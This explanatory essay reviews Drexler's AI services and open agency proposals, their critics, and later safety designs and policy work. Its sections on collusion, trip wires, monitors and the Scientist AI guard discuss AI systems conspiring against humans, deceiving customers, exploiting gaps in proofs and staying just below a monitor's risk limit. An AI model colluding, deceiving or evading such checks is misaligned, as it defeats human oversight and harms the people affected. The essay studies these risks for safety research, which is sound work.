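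Drexler argued that separate roles are still useful even if one model can do everything. Machine-learning researchers often cite the "bitter lesson", that simple systems have repeatedly outperformed complicated ones. Drexler replied that this lesson is about how to build models and has little bearing on how to use them. A "universal model would not imply a universal prompt", he wrote, because the model would still need different instructions for each job, and people want a division of work they can follow.

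This answers Shah's argument about end-to-end training better than Drexler could in 2019. The answer works as long as developers train the model first and design the workflow afterwards. If they instead reward a model for completing whole projects, training can also shape the workflow, and may produce one that people cannot follow.

On research priorities, *Role Architectures* argues that if people can use general intelligence safely in bounded roles, they can get its benefits without solving the alignment of a unified agent. It adds that a solution would not make the world safe either, because irresponsible developers could ignore it. One commenter expected that once powerful models were openly available, dozens or hundreds of people would try to make them self-preserving and malicious "just because".

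### Would the components collude?

Critics, auditors and competing planners are useful only if they do not conspire against the people they work for. Drexler had addressed this risk in section 20 of the report. In 2022 he published an adapted version of that section, complaining that many researchers simply assumed that superintelligent systems would act as one.

Drexler listed conditions that make collusion among AI systems easier or harder. It is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. It is harder among many different systems with opposed objectives and limited communication, especially if each makes a single decision knowing little about the others and one defector can expose the plot. Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the second set of conditions, such as getting better answers from competing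 proposals and having independent critics find mistakes.

Drexler argued only that some arrangements can prevent collusion. An example of a system that would collude does not refute this, and he asked opponents for an argument that covered every arrangement.

Yudkowsky gave the main objection in the comments. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is presumptuous to expect that people can prevent it, because the systems may find a way their designers never considered. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach required "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and granted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate.

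Other readers argued about how strongly the systems' interests conflict. Suppose two AIs with different goals can either help people, who will later switch them both off, or overthrow people and toss a coin for control of the world. If each values its own control at 1 and everything else at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and being switched off is worth 0, so they should conspire. If each instead values the other's control at −1, the coin toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and neither gains by conspiring. Different goals are therefore not enough to prevent a conspiracy. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes a later version of Yudkowsky's objection. It accepts as plausible that highly intelligent systems would come to reason alike and so cooperate, but holds that the case for an alliance does not depend on this.

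The example assumes that both AIs are confident the plot will work. Drexler's conditions are meant to undermine that confidence, since a critic that colludes without knowing what the others will do risks exposure. One commenter pointed out that people would stop using a model they caught deceiving them. Another noted that dictators keep their inner circles small to make coups harder, which suggests that adding members does not always prevent conspiracies. A researcher otherwise persuaded by Drexler thought preventing collusion would require careful design and large groups, and agreed with Yudkowsky about unrestricted contests between two superintelligent systems.

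Role architectures make collusion harder for Drexler to rule out. He lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easy, and a planner and critic that share a model are about as similar as two systems can be. In the retrospective, he answers that developers can vary models through training and prompts, and need not give them shared memories or ways to communicate. Developers can do this, but they lose some of the savings from using one model for everything.

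Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagreed about what to do with systems that did not collude. Yudkowsky asked how such systems would save the world from stronger ones that might appear six months later. Drexler wanted to use the non-colluding systems to plan attacks and defences, then build the defences first, which he described as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Yudkowsky preferred a single system that thought only about one technology, because AIs set to catch one another's lies would have to become good at thinking about deception.

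### An agent that makes money

Several comments on the retrospective challenged Drexler's claim that unified agents offer no compelling value. One reader gave the example of an AGI agent with the open-ended task of earning money for its owner, with little or no supervision. The reader argued that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but would not do the same for an individual "who wants more dollars in their bank account".

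Somebody could run such a business through an open agency. The planners would propose ventures, the owner would approve some, and other agents would carry them out. But the owner's attention would limit the business. Suppose the owner has an hour a day and spends ten minutes on each proposal. The owner could approve at most six ventures a day, which would earn $600 if each earned $100. An unsupervised agent that started 600 worse ventures a day, each earning $10, would earn $6,000.

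This objection is stronger than most from 2019 because it does not depend on an agent being more intelligent or more efficient at any particular task. The agent is valuable because it decides what to do next without asking. Some of its profit may come from deceiving customers or exploiting gaps in the law, which would harm other people. Drexler may therefore be right that society does not need such agents, but their owners could still have good reason to want them. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* includes when people would want agents in its list of questions he leaves open.

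Other readers debated whether military needs would favor unified agents. One thought responsible people would need them as guardians, since an open agency would take longer to observe an attack, decide on a response and act. Another replied that armies test weapons before accepting them, and would turn to a self-modifying system only if they were already losing. One response was that an army might need the option as a deterrent, because an enemy that automated slightly more could react faster. Another commenter doubted that armies wanted the cleverest possible machine, and thought officers would prefer a swarm of cheap, mass-produced drones.

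### From designing AI to changing incentives

Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects*, which began in 2024, returns to the strategic questions that the retrospective omitted. About half of its articles between June 2024 and June 2025 concern security, competition between states or the division of future wealth, and the rest cover topics such as software and the organisation of knowledge. Drexler presents these topics as connected, since verification could make new security arrangements possible and abundance could change what countries compete for.

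Drexler's later writing makes recognisably the same technical argument in new words. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) starts from warnings by Turing, Minsky and others that machines might take control, and answers that people can use advanced AI for safety without trusting it. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) describes models that direct specialised agents, and suggests that being a generalist is a specialised role in such a system. This makes room for general models without putting them in charge of everything. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (November 2025) returns to the contrast between AI systems and evolved creatures.

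Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the turn of 2026, brings together 27 articles. It treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply to problems, and calls open agencies "agency architectures". It gives more attention than the report did to what such systems would let people build. Drexler uses "implementation capacity" to mean the ability to design, produce and deploy complicated things at scale.

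Drexler thinks a huge increase in this capacity would make a race for dominance less attractive. Suppose a country has 1 unit of resources now and the world will have 1,000. Cooperation would give the country 500 units for certain. Racing would give it 900 if it won and leave it with 1 if it lost. A government that values every unit equally should race if its chance of winning is above about 56%. Drexler instead assumes that each doubling is worth the same, however rich a country already is, so the government should race only if its chance is above ln 500 / ln 900, or about 91%. He argues that nobody can be that confident about an AI race. If losing meant destruction, the required chance would be higher still.

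Drexler acknowledges that wealth does not settle the matter, because governments also fear what their rivals might do with their wealth. He therefore proposes defensive weapons on a large scale, and "structured transparency", which would let countries check for particular threats without revealing all their secrets. Its tools include automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors can ask and rules requiring several parties to approve access. This partly answers Steiner's charge that a stable world of services would be a police state. But somebody still has to run the system, and a government that controls its inspectors can use them against its citizens.

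Drexler does not expect governments to adopt any of this soon, but he wants analysts to prepare plans that leaders can take up when their existing policies fail. In 2019 he called the services model mostly descriptive, but he now says he is analysing options, and that "predictions and odds are for spectators". Yet in the same essay he counts the spread of systems with many components as a sign that his framework anticipated the direction of AI. If the framework makes no predictions, its agreement with later events is not much evidence for it.

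Reactions to this work are as divided as they were to the report. One commenter on the EA Forum called *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* their biggest update on existential risk since ChatGPT. Another listed forecasts Drexler made in 1995, including molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a substantial economy outside the solar system by 2026, and asked why anybody should trust him now. The guide's author replied that Drexler was better at describing possible technologies than at dating them. On LessWrong, a reader of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* found the newsletter "pretty seriously unreadable" and complained that its metaphors didn't explain any mechanisms.

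### Automated AI research

Drexler's account of automated research has changed least. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* repeats that AI speeds up its own development through many tools, with people passing improvements from one to another. The whole field can therefore accelerate without any single tool improving itself. For example, researchers once worked out the mathematics for training each kind of neural network by hand, until software took over that job and made new designs much easier to try. Better methods of choosing training settings can cut the number of trial runs by a factor of ten or more.

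Drexler thinks this process is in its early stages. Some tools handle routine work, such as checking data, choosing a model and tuning its settings. Others help with new ideas, for instance by finding a good version of a new network design or writing low-level code to run it fast on graphics chips. He now thinks research tasks will eventually be fully automated and that only the timing is uncertain. His evidence is a set of examples, which support the direction of the 2019 forecast better than they show how much of the research AI already does.

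Drexler mainly changed the role of general models. The report described separate tools for separate research tasks. In his revised model, language models write code, use the other tools and help train other models. He is willing to call the combination of these models and tools made on demand artificial, general and intelligent, but he says it looks nothing like the single AGI people had expected.

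Some people still expect this collection of tools to collapse into one opaque, wilful agent. Drexler answers that people are now working strenuously to prevent this, and he thinks their effort is probably adequate. But if preventing it takes strenuous effort, something must be pushing development toward such an agent, which fits the critics' view of agents better than his claim that they offer no compelling value.

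## Which later system designs draw on it?

Many later designs divide a capable AI system into limited parts, but this is weak evidence of Drexler's influence because engineers have always built large systems out of parts. The text of the later works is better evidence. Some cite Drexler as the source of an idea they use. Others use his terms or involve his colleagues, which makes influence likely but doesn't show what he contributed. The rest only resemble his model and may have other origins.

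Counting links between posts is a poor substitute for this test. More than forty posts and comments link to Drexler's 2023 post on open agencies, but many are passing remarks, copies on a second forum, or posts by Drexler himself. People can also pick up an idea from a conversation or an unpublished draft and never cite it.

### Two attempts to build on the report

Vojtěch Kovařík's *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, posted in April 2020, takes its subject and vocabulary from Drexler's report. Kovařík thought that few researchers had followed up on the report because "task" and "service" were too loosely defined for formal work. He proposed a simple model, a network of services that pass messages to one another, so that researchers could study how the network's behaviour depends on the services and the connections between them.

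A 2011 incident shows why the connections matter. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and a biology book reached more than $23 million. Nobody could have found the fault by testing either program alone.

The model's weakness is that it is general enough to fit almost any software, and it predicts little until somebody specifies what the services do. The model did not develop into a field of research. Olivia Lee wrote about the subject a year later and cited Drexler's report but nothing by Kovařík.

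*A Proposal for Building Safety Benchmarking Services in CAIS systems* (Lee, 2021), written for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, draws directly on the report and repeats its definition of a service. It proposes safety checks that would work for any system that follows Drexler's design. Before a service was released, some of the checking services would help engineers see what it had learned, and others would attack it with misleading inputs. Services that learn by trial and error would practise in simulations first.

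Lee compared two ways of scoring that practice. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds give the system a reward to maximise but also keep a hidden score of how safely it behaves. Two standard learning programs did poorly on the hidden score, which Lee found unsurprising because nobody had trained them on it. OpenAI's Safety Gym gives the system a separate penalty for unsafe behaviour and requires it to keep that penalty low while it learns. Lee preferred this approach, though it can only penalise dangers that somebody has thought of. A hidden score may show whether the system also behaves safely around other dangers.

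After release, monitors would watch for unusual behaviour, and engineers would add "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that a service could exploit but shouldn't. If a service exploited one, engineers would freeze and retrain that service. Lee recommended putting trip wires in simple services, such as those that control a robot's motors, because loopholes in a planning service are much harder to anticipate. Lee expected the alarms to propagate upwards and stop the higher-level services too.

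That leaves a gap where Drexler's critics saw the most danger, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary motor commands, none of which would set off an alarm. Lee also suggests that freezing services while they work stops errors from spreading, but a frozen translator that gets a sentence wrong still passes the error to any service that uses the translation. The proposal appears to have had no direct successor, although monitoring and adversarial testing have become common for other reasons.

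### Proof before action

The most ambitious design came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as davidad. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) described a system that would be powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI without becoming a danger itself. Some of its components would learn how the world works and what people want, others would plan, and others would act. His precedent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

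A country might use such a system to run its electricity grid, a far smaller job than the ones davidad had in mind. AI services called modellers help engineers write a mathematical model of the power stations, the demand and the weather. People have to understand the finished model as well as they understand existing science. Other services, called elicitors, help people express what they want in the model's language, such as keeping the chance of a national blackout in any year below 1%. A planning system then looks for a way to run the grid, and a checking program has to prove that, if the model is right, the plan meets the requirement. Finally, people review the plan and vote on whether to use it.

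davidad did not expect anyone to write a single correct model, so the proof has to cover a whole range of them. Say three plausible models put the chance of a blackout under some plan at 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%. Their average is about 0.8%, which would pass. Under davidad's rule the plan fails, because the worst of the three is above the limit. If C is the set of models and π is the plan, the rule is

max over P in C of P(blackout | π) ≤ 1%.

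Any mixture of the three models gives a figure between 0.1% and 2%, so a checker that tests all three also covers every mixture.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people can use a clever AI without trusting it. In one method, the checker divides all possible situations into groups and proves a limit for each group, while the AI only suggests where to divide them. Bad suggestions waste time, but they can't get a false proof accepted. For the same reason, davidad thought AIs in this role would have little opportunity to coordinate with one another or seek power.

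### Whose open agency?

davidad published his Open Agency Architecture proposal two months before Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* came out, although the name suggests that he took the design from Drexler. The two were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute when Drexler's post appeared. davidad's post now links to Drexler's, but that link must have been added later, and the main text does not name Drexler. The Alignment Forum's *Open Agency Architecture* page credits the proposal to both men, among others.

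On this evidence, the architecture uses Drexler's terms and came out of his workplace. It also draws directly on his argument that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, which davidad largely accepts in the comments. The proof requirement has a different background, and davidad acknowledges a lot of similarity to Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI. By March 2024 he had stopped calling his own plan "Open Agency Architecture", but he still described his newer work as *an* open agency architecture, as though this were a general type.

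The two men also differ on safety, since Drexler relies on giving each system a small job, while davidad relies on the proof to make a more agent-like system acceptable. In davidad's plan, short-lived systems do much of the detailed work, but a top-level policy sets their goals and might run for several decades. Although this policy has a deadline, it is much closer to a unified agent than to Drexler's translator.

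Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already raised the most serious objection to designs of this kind with Drexler. Soares expected that dividing a system into services would either lose whatever makes intelligence powerful or leave enough general intelligence in one of the parts to bring back the whole alignment problem. davidad answered that the general intelligence would be in the planning stage, where the formal requirements would direct it. He accepted that this approach avoids the central problem, if that problem is how to build an AI that humanity would be happy to defer to forever. He called the approach a compromise, made because time was short and theory was not ready.

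A reader replied that the central problem was more modest than that and would arise sooner. An AI has to gain understanding that people lack, without killing them, and would presumably do so while building the model of the world. davidad expected that stage mostly to organise existing science. He thought superhuman ingenuity would be needed later, in engineering, which the checker covers.

Another reader tried to reduce the plan to a toy case, in which the AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of importance. People would write the theorem that a given policy achieves this under every model in the set, and an untrusted AI would search for a policy and a proof. The reader pointed out that finding such a policy might amount to building and aligning a general AI anyway, and that a system that could find one could also exploit any gap in the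 theorem. In the grid example, a plan that depends on bribing an inspector could pass if the model didn't include inspectors. According to this reader, davidad agreed that a small working demonstration should be possible and said it was on his list.

Two later proposals build on the plan in davidad's post, and so draw on Drexler only indirectly. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, from May 2023, proposed open-source projects, mainly on setting the agenda and modelling the world, and left the checking of policies to others. *Gaia Network*, from December 2023, presented its approach as a more incremental route to the same goal.

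### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024, Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, turned the central idea into a family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. These approaches require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Each component can be stronger or weaker, so a developer could begin with partial assurance and improve it. The connection to Drexler is through Dalrymple. The components themselves have little to do with services, since a single enormous agent would also qualify if somebody could prove it safe.

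*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model need not describe everything. It can leave out details that don't affect safety and allow for a wide range of outcomes where knowledge is poor. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold without predicting which cars will cross it, provided the assumed load is heavy enough.

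This reply works well for bridges and grids, but less well for systems that deal with people. Suppose an AI negotiates contracts. A model broad enough to include everything the other side might believe or do would probably include some disaster, so the verifier would reject every plan. Narrowing the model would let some plans through, but it might leave out the disaster that actually happens.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

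By then, davidad was running Safeguarded AI, a government programme based on these ideas. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, committed £59 million to it. As Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* explains, the programme originally aimed to combine scientific models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted safety guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

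One part of the programme would create the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to real problems. ARIA cancelled most of the training part in late 2025, before choosing the teams for its main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities he had meant to fund, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

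The applications changed too. ARIA had intended to show that companies could offer AI through an interface with guarantees, as a much safer alternative to selling access to a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from earlier in 2026, this plan depended on developers not making risky, general AI openly available, and events had ruled that out. ARIA therefore dropped the next round of industrial projects in favour of cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and davidad became an adviser.

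The abandoned demonstration was the part of the programme closest to Drexler's hopes, because it would have put a bounded, checked product in competition with a general one. ARIA dropped it because general models were on sale before it could run the comparison, not because it found that bounded products perform badly.

In the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to the tools. Large groups of AI agents would use them to write software along with proofs that it is correct, and people would concentrate on checking what the proofs assume. The plan does not mention Drexler, but it has something in common with his later writing on using AI without having to trust it.

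The new focus has a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme. It showed that software with mathematical proofs of correctness could withstand sustained attacks by expert hackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that they were impractical for most projects, and Ammann expects AI to change that. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

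Software suits this approach because its world model is relatively easy to write. A program's possible behaviour follows from its code and the machine it runs on, whereas there are no equations for a country's politics. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that people could prove an AI with wide powers is safe. Ammann also acknowledges that the benefits depend on how reliable and well aligned the AI agents are, and that it is an open question whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030.

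### Taking an agent apart

Two posts from 2024 return to the question of what parts make up an agent and whether people can build them separately. In *Decomposing Agency*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas list four things an agent needs: goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to act. Someone making tea, for example, wants a cup of it, knows where the kettle is, plans to go downstairs, and has hands to make it with. A person has all four, but an organisation can get them from different people, as when a company's owners set its aims, consultants write its plans and contractors carry them out.

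Cotton-Barratt had worked at the same institute as Drexler, and the post contrasts such arrangements with "unitary" agents, the word Drexler had used the year before. These links make Drexler's influence likely. The post also draws finer distinctions than Drexler's contrast between services and agents. For instance, a system can have three of the four ingredients and become an agent only when somebody connects it to the fourth.

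The ease of separating an agent's parts is also the main reason for doubt, since it may make them easier to put together. Wei Dai had asked Shah in 2019 what would stop somebody from joining a planner to an executor. Planning may also be hard to separate from goals, since a planner that compares thousands of options needs some way of deciding which deserve attention. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say they are exploring concepts and make no strong claims about how easy such systems would be to build. Their post gives designers terms for describing these systems more than a design that somebody could test.

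*Constructability*, by Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is more practical. Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Gédéon and Segerie suggest using language models to write the new AI as ordinary code instead. Each improvement would then be a code change that people could inspect, test and reverse. The finished system need not contain the language model that wrote it.

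Segerie had co-written a long explanation of davidad's plan, and davidad gave feedback on *Constructability*, so its link to Drexler is at least second-hand. *Constructability* adds a way to get readable parts without giving up the abilities of opaque models, because those models do the programming. In 2019 Drexler expected engineers and automated tools to assemble the parts, but he had no general system that could write them.

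Shah's point that learned vision systems beat hand-designed ones counts against this proposal too. If recognising a cat takes millions of small adjustments, a program that spells them out may be as hard to understand as the network. Gédéon and Segerie can reply that a language model can keep working on code long after a human programmer would give up, and that programs for some tasks could include a small network inside otherwise readable code.

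*Constructability* described a prototype and sought funding to continue, but leading AI developers have kept training large networks. By Ammann's account, AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to check it has not kept up. Readable code helps only if someone has time to read it, so the approach now needs the kind of automated checking that ARIA is funding.

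### Supervising the steps

Ought, a non-profit research group that built an AI research assistant called Elicit, arrived at a similar structure through Christiano's work on breaking questions into easier ones. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun compared training an AI by rewarding good final results with dividing the work into steps that people understand and judging each step. They argued that judging the steps is safer, and more useful when results take decades to appear. For example, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they understood how its parts worked, without having to launch a thousand telescopes and keep the best design.

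Ought's approach resembles Drexler's preference for separate parts with readable communication between them, but the resemblance does not show that Ought took the idea from him. A system could also follow one idea without the other, since one model could do all the steps under supervision, and a narrow service could learn entirely from results.

The evidence is mixed on whether supervising a model's steps can compete with rewarding its results. OpenAI researchers reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that a model trained to judge each line of a mathematical solution was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. The solutions it picked were correct for 78% of a sample of hard problems. But the Chinese company DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct answers when it trained its R1 reasoning model, and listed judging individual steps among the approaches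 that had not worked well. Developers have a strong reason to reward results where a computer can easily check the answer. Ought's case for supervising steps remains better for policy advice or long-range forecasts, where answers can't be checked in time.

### Emulating human reasoning

Conjecture, a London AI company, published *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023, the same week as Drexler's post on open agencies. In it, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed building systems that reason as people do, in steps that people can follow, instead of starting with a very powerful AI and then aligning it. They wanted these systems to have predictable limits and to rely as little as possible on networks that nobody understands.

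The similarity was obvious enough that a reader linked to Drexler's post in the comments the next day, but that isn't evidence of where Leahy and Alfour got the idea. The two proposals also rest on different reasoning. Drexler warns against thinking of AI as a kind of person, whereas Conjecture wanted to copy human thinking because people have long experience of what other people can and can't do.

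The proposal did not explain how to confirm that a system reasons like a person. A language model trained on human writing can produce a convincing list of steps after reaching its answer some other way. Human-like reasoning might not be enough for safety either, since people lie and seize power, and a copy of human reasoning that ran a thousand times faster would no longer have human limits. Leahy and Alfour called the plan "naive" in its subtitle and presented it as an early sketch. They could answer that a system confined to human-like steps would at least fail in familiar ways, but that depends on the confinement, which they had not yet designed.

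### A scientist without goals

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is closer to tool AI than to a collection of services. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. This separation of theories from inference follows from Bengio's own research on probability and machine learning, and does not depend on dividing the economy's work among services. He does share colleagues with davidad, having co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and worked with ARIA's programme.

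Bengio's Scientist AI would be very general, because he removes the system's goals instead of limiting its task as Drexler does. It could know as much about bioweapons as about vaccines but, if the design works, would have no preference about which of them people make.

Wei Dai's objection to planning services applies fully to Scientist AI. Anyone can ask a very good predictor which action would most probably make them rich, take that action and ask again. The predictor and the loop together are an agent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could use the system this way, so access to it would need controls. They also propose using it to restrain existing agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was above a limit.

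The limit would have to be extremely low for a busy agent. Suppose the rule allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, all at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 97%. Most actions would be far safer than the limit, but an agent that had learned where the limit was could stay just below it. The guard would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single actions, which requires understanding what the agent is trying to do. Bengio's proposal has also become prominent in arguments about AI policy.

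### Societies of specialists

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (March 2026), Belova, Kansal and three colleagues at Princeton propose replacing one giant model with "societies" of small models, each superhuman in a single field. The design looks very much like Drexler's original picture. A general model of modest size would receive a question about a new drug, for example, send the legal part to one specialist and the biochemistry to another, and combine their findings. Owners could replace one specialist without retraining the rest.

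Belova and colleagues' reasons for proposing a society of specialists mostly concern energy and quality of reasoning, while Drexler's mostly concerned strategy and safety. They argue that today's models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise rules. They would therefore write down the concepts and relationships of medicine or law in a similarly precise form, generate exercises from them, and train models of roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on those exercises. They trace the idea of a society of specialists to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Drexler had discussed AI with Minsky, so Minsky's ideas may have influenced both proposals.

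The energy saved depends on how much text the specialists must exchange. For example, a coordinating model with 3 billion parameters and three specialists with 8 billion each have 27 billion in total, about a fifteenth as many as a general model with 400 billion. If energy use rises in proportion to parameters and to the amount of text, the society stops saving energy once it needs about fifteen times as much text to reach an answer. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which makes the initial saving smaller.

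The coordinating model is a harder problem because it needs enough knowledge of drugs to recognize that a question has a legal side, and enough knowledge of both fields to detect when two specialists have misinterpreted each other. Ngo raised the same difficulty about Drexler's services in 2019. Belova and colleagues answer that the written-down concepts would give the specialists a common language. That should help with questions that fit within known fields, but it would help less with a discovery that makes people redraw the boundaries between fields, because the coordinator would still divide its questions along the old ones.

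## How has it been used to argue for tool AI in policy?

Drexler offered CAIS mainly as a description of where AI was already heading. If he was right, governments hardly needed to favour bounded services, because companies would choose them anyway. Most of the people who later used the model in policy arguments wanted AI to develop roughly as Drexler described, but thought it would not do so without new laws.

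The shift began in the comments under Shah's summary, where ryan_b argued that money spent on bounded services is not spent on agents. Another commenter was most excited by the model as a basis for "setting policy and missions" at organisations working on AI, in ways that might delay AGI, but recalled that Drexler, when they last talked, thought he was explaining something that would happen regardless. A third called the model a "local solution". One laboratory can decide to build only services, but that doesn't stop another from building an agent.

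### Approved specialists and "glue AIs"

Roman Leventov's *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (November 2023) proposed a legal structure for a world of AI services. The dilemma is that strict approval rules may keep AI from helping with bioweapons or terrorism, but they also tend to leave a few large companies in control. Leventov thought most opponents of regulation were really worried about this concentration of power, and about those companies' political and ethical views spreading through their products.

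Leventov proposes separating expert knowledge from general conversation. Each specialised service would cover one field, such as materials science, rocketry or virology, and would need a regulator's approval. Its developers would remove dangerous knowledge or restrict it to users with security clearance. Competition authorities would require the services to be developed by independent organisations, so that no company owned them all. Users would reach them through "glue AIs", language models of modest ability that call the relevant services. Anyone could build a glue AI or publish its code, provided they had not trained it on deep specialist knowledge. Developers might demonstrate this by using approved datasets, or with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

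The post does not name Drexler, but it uses the term "open agency" and mentions davidad's architecture. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* page lists it with other posts on the subject. The post is closer to the 2019 report than to Drexler's own open agency model, because it divides AI by field of knowledge, whereas Drexler had by then moved to dividing it by role. The language models developed between the report and the post make division by field harder, because they pick up chemistry and medicine from the same text that teaches them to converse. A glue AI that knew no virology also might not recognise a virology question phrased innocently.

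Leventov also accepted that the plan would require "nasty compute surveillance", perhaps including chips that run only approved models. A reader asked how anyone could enforce this worldwide, since American and European regulators have power only in their own territory.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The most detailed policy case that cites Drexler is Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and encourage "Tool AI" instead. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, but the essay gives his own views rather than the institute's official position.

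Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (acting with little human involvement), generality (handling many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). A bidding program at an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable, but none of them has the other two properties to a high degree. Aguirre thinks the danger is greatest when one system is strong in all three, because that combination makes people effective and would let machines replace them.

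In this account, tool AI is AI that people can control and that avoids the triple combination. It does not have to be weak or harmless. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. It could also combine several AI components and ordinary programs that work together in ways people can follow, so that only the whole system is both very general and very capable.

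Aguirre cites Drexler in a footnote supporting the claim that people could build general tools out of readable parts. The footnote names the "Comprehensive AI Services" model and the open agency architecture of "Dalrymple and others" as detailed versions of this idea. The three-part definition of AGI and the proposed laws have other origins.

In the same footnote, Aguirre concedes that modular systems might take more engineering effort than one enormous network. In 2019, Shah and Ngo treated this as a reason to expect services to lose to more unified systems. Aguirre accepts that forecast but uses it to argue for limits on computation, which would make the safer design, which he takes from Drexler, "also the more practical one".

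Drexler worried about open-ended goals, whereas Aguirre worries about autonomy. A robot that acts alone on a short, limited job can therefore be a service in Drexler's sense. Aguirre considers a very capable "oracle" fairly safe if it only answers questions, although Wei Dai had pointed out that a planner can write a catastrophic plan without acting on it. Aguirre would also forbid systems that can autonomously improve themselves, and a law would have to specify whether that includes Drexler's services, which improve one another.

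### Limits on computation

Aguirre's firmest proposal limits the computation that goes into an AI system, measured in FLOP (single additions or multiplications of numbers). Developers would report any system that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit anything above 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and could adjust these figures later. A cluster running at the maximum speed would reach the maximum total in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

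The speed limit would restrict some systems much more than others. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, so a system at the limit could run about 30,000 copies of it. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match people's speed on a set of visual puzzles, so a single copy working at that rate would reach the limit.

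Aguirre's rules for counting computation strongly affect whether a system of services exceeds the limit. He counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every model involved, and stops only where a person made a significant change to the input. Suppose 60 services contribute to one answer with no person in between, and developers trained each from scratch with as much computation as GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the limit. If developers instead adapt all 60 from a single model of that size, using 1% of the original training computation for each, the total is only 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the shared training counts once.

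This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, because the count restarts whenever a person makes a revision. It also favours services descended from one model, which makes it expensive to have the variety of critics and planners that Drexler wanted.

Enforcement would rely on hardware. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those used for AI. The chips could contain features that let a regulator check where they are, limit how many others they connect to, or require a renewed licence after a set amount of computing. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers a signed message within a thousandth of a second cannot be on another continent. Aguirre suggests that the United States begin with a pause on the largest training runs, then introduce licensing and negotiate an agreement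 with China and other countries, overseen by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

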